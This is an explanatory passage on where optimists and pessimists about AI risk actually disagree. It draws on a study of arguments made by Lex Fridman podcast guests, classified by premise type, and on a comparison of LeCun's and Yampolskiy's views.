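Hopes may influence what people expect AI to do more than when they expect it to arrive. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expected it at different times. A hopeful person and a fearful one could both expect highly capable AI in 2035 but predict very different consequences.

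### What the two sides actually disagree about

People on both sides of the debate about AI risk accuse each other of bad motives, as Huang and his critics did. The largest analysis of the debate doesn't measure how often each side does this.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests said about AI's risks on 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to break each argument into premises and classify each premise as a fact, forecast, cause, definition or value. Two people checked 200 of the arguments and had no objection to 196. The scheme has no separate category for accusations of motive, and Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do.

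One study compared pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and identified where each pair first diverged. About 40% of these points concerned cause and effect, such as whether many good AI systems could restrain a bad one. Another 26% concerned forecasts, 19% facts and 11% values. In the debate about jobs, nearly half concerned forecasts.

One comparison was between Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what current AI can do. They disagree mainly about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

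People who disagree about causes and forecasts may still be influenced by their wishes. Someone with a motive would also argue in those terms, rather than say that the danger must be distant because they want it to be. Forecasts also leave more room for wishes than facts do, because nobody can look up the answer yet.

Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts either, and Fridman's questions shape what they say. Pessimists gave slightly more premises per conclusion than optimists (5.85 against 5.47), perhaps because they had thought harder, or simply because they expected the host and audience to need more convincing.

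One of the most common optimistic arguments about existential risk, made by ten speakers, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Koçak and colleagues were studying arguments about risk, so they didn't compare this one with the speakers' own dates for cures and other benefits. The recordings are public, so someone could check whether those ten speakers expect the cures to take just as long.
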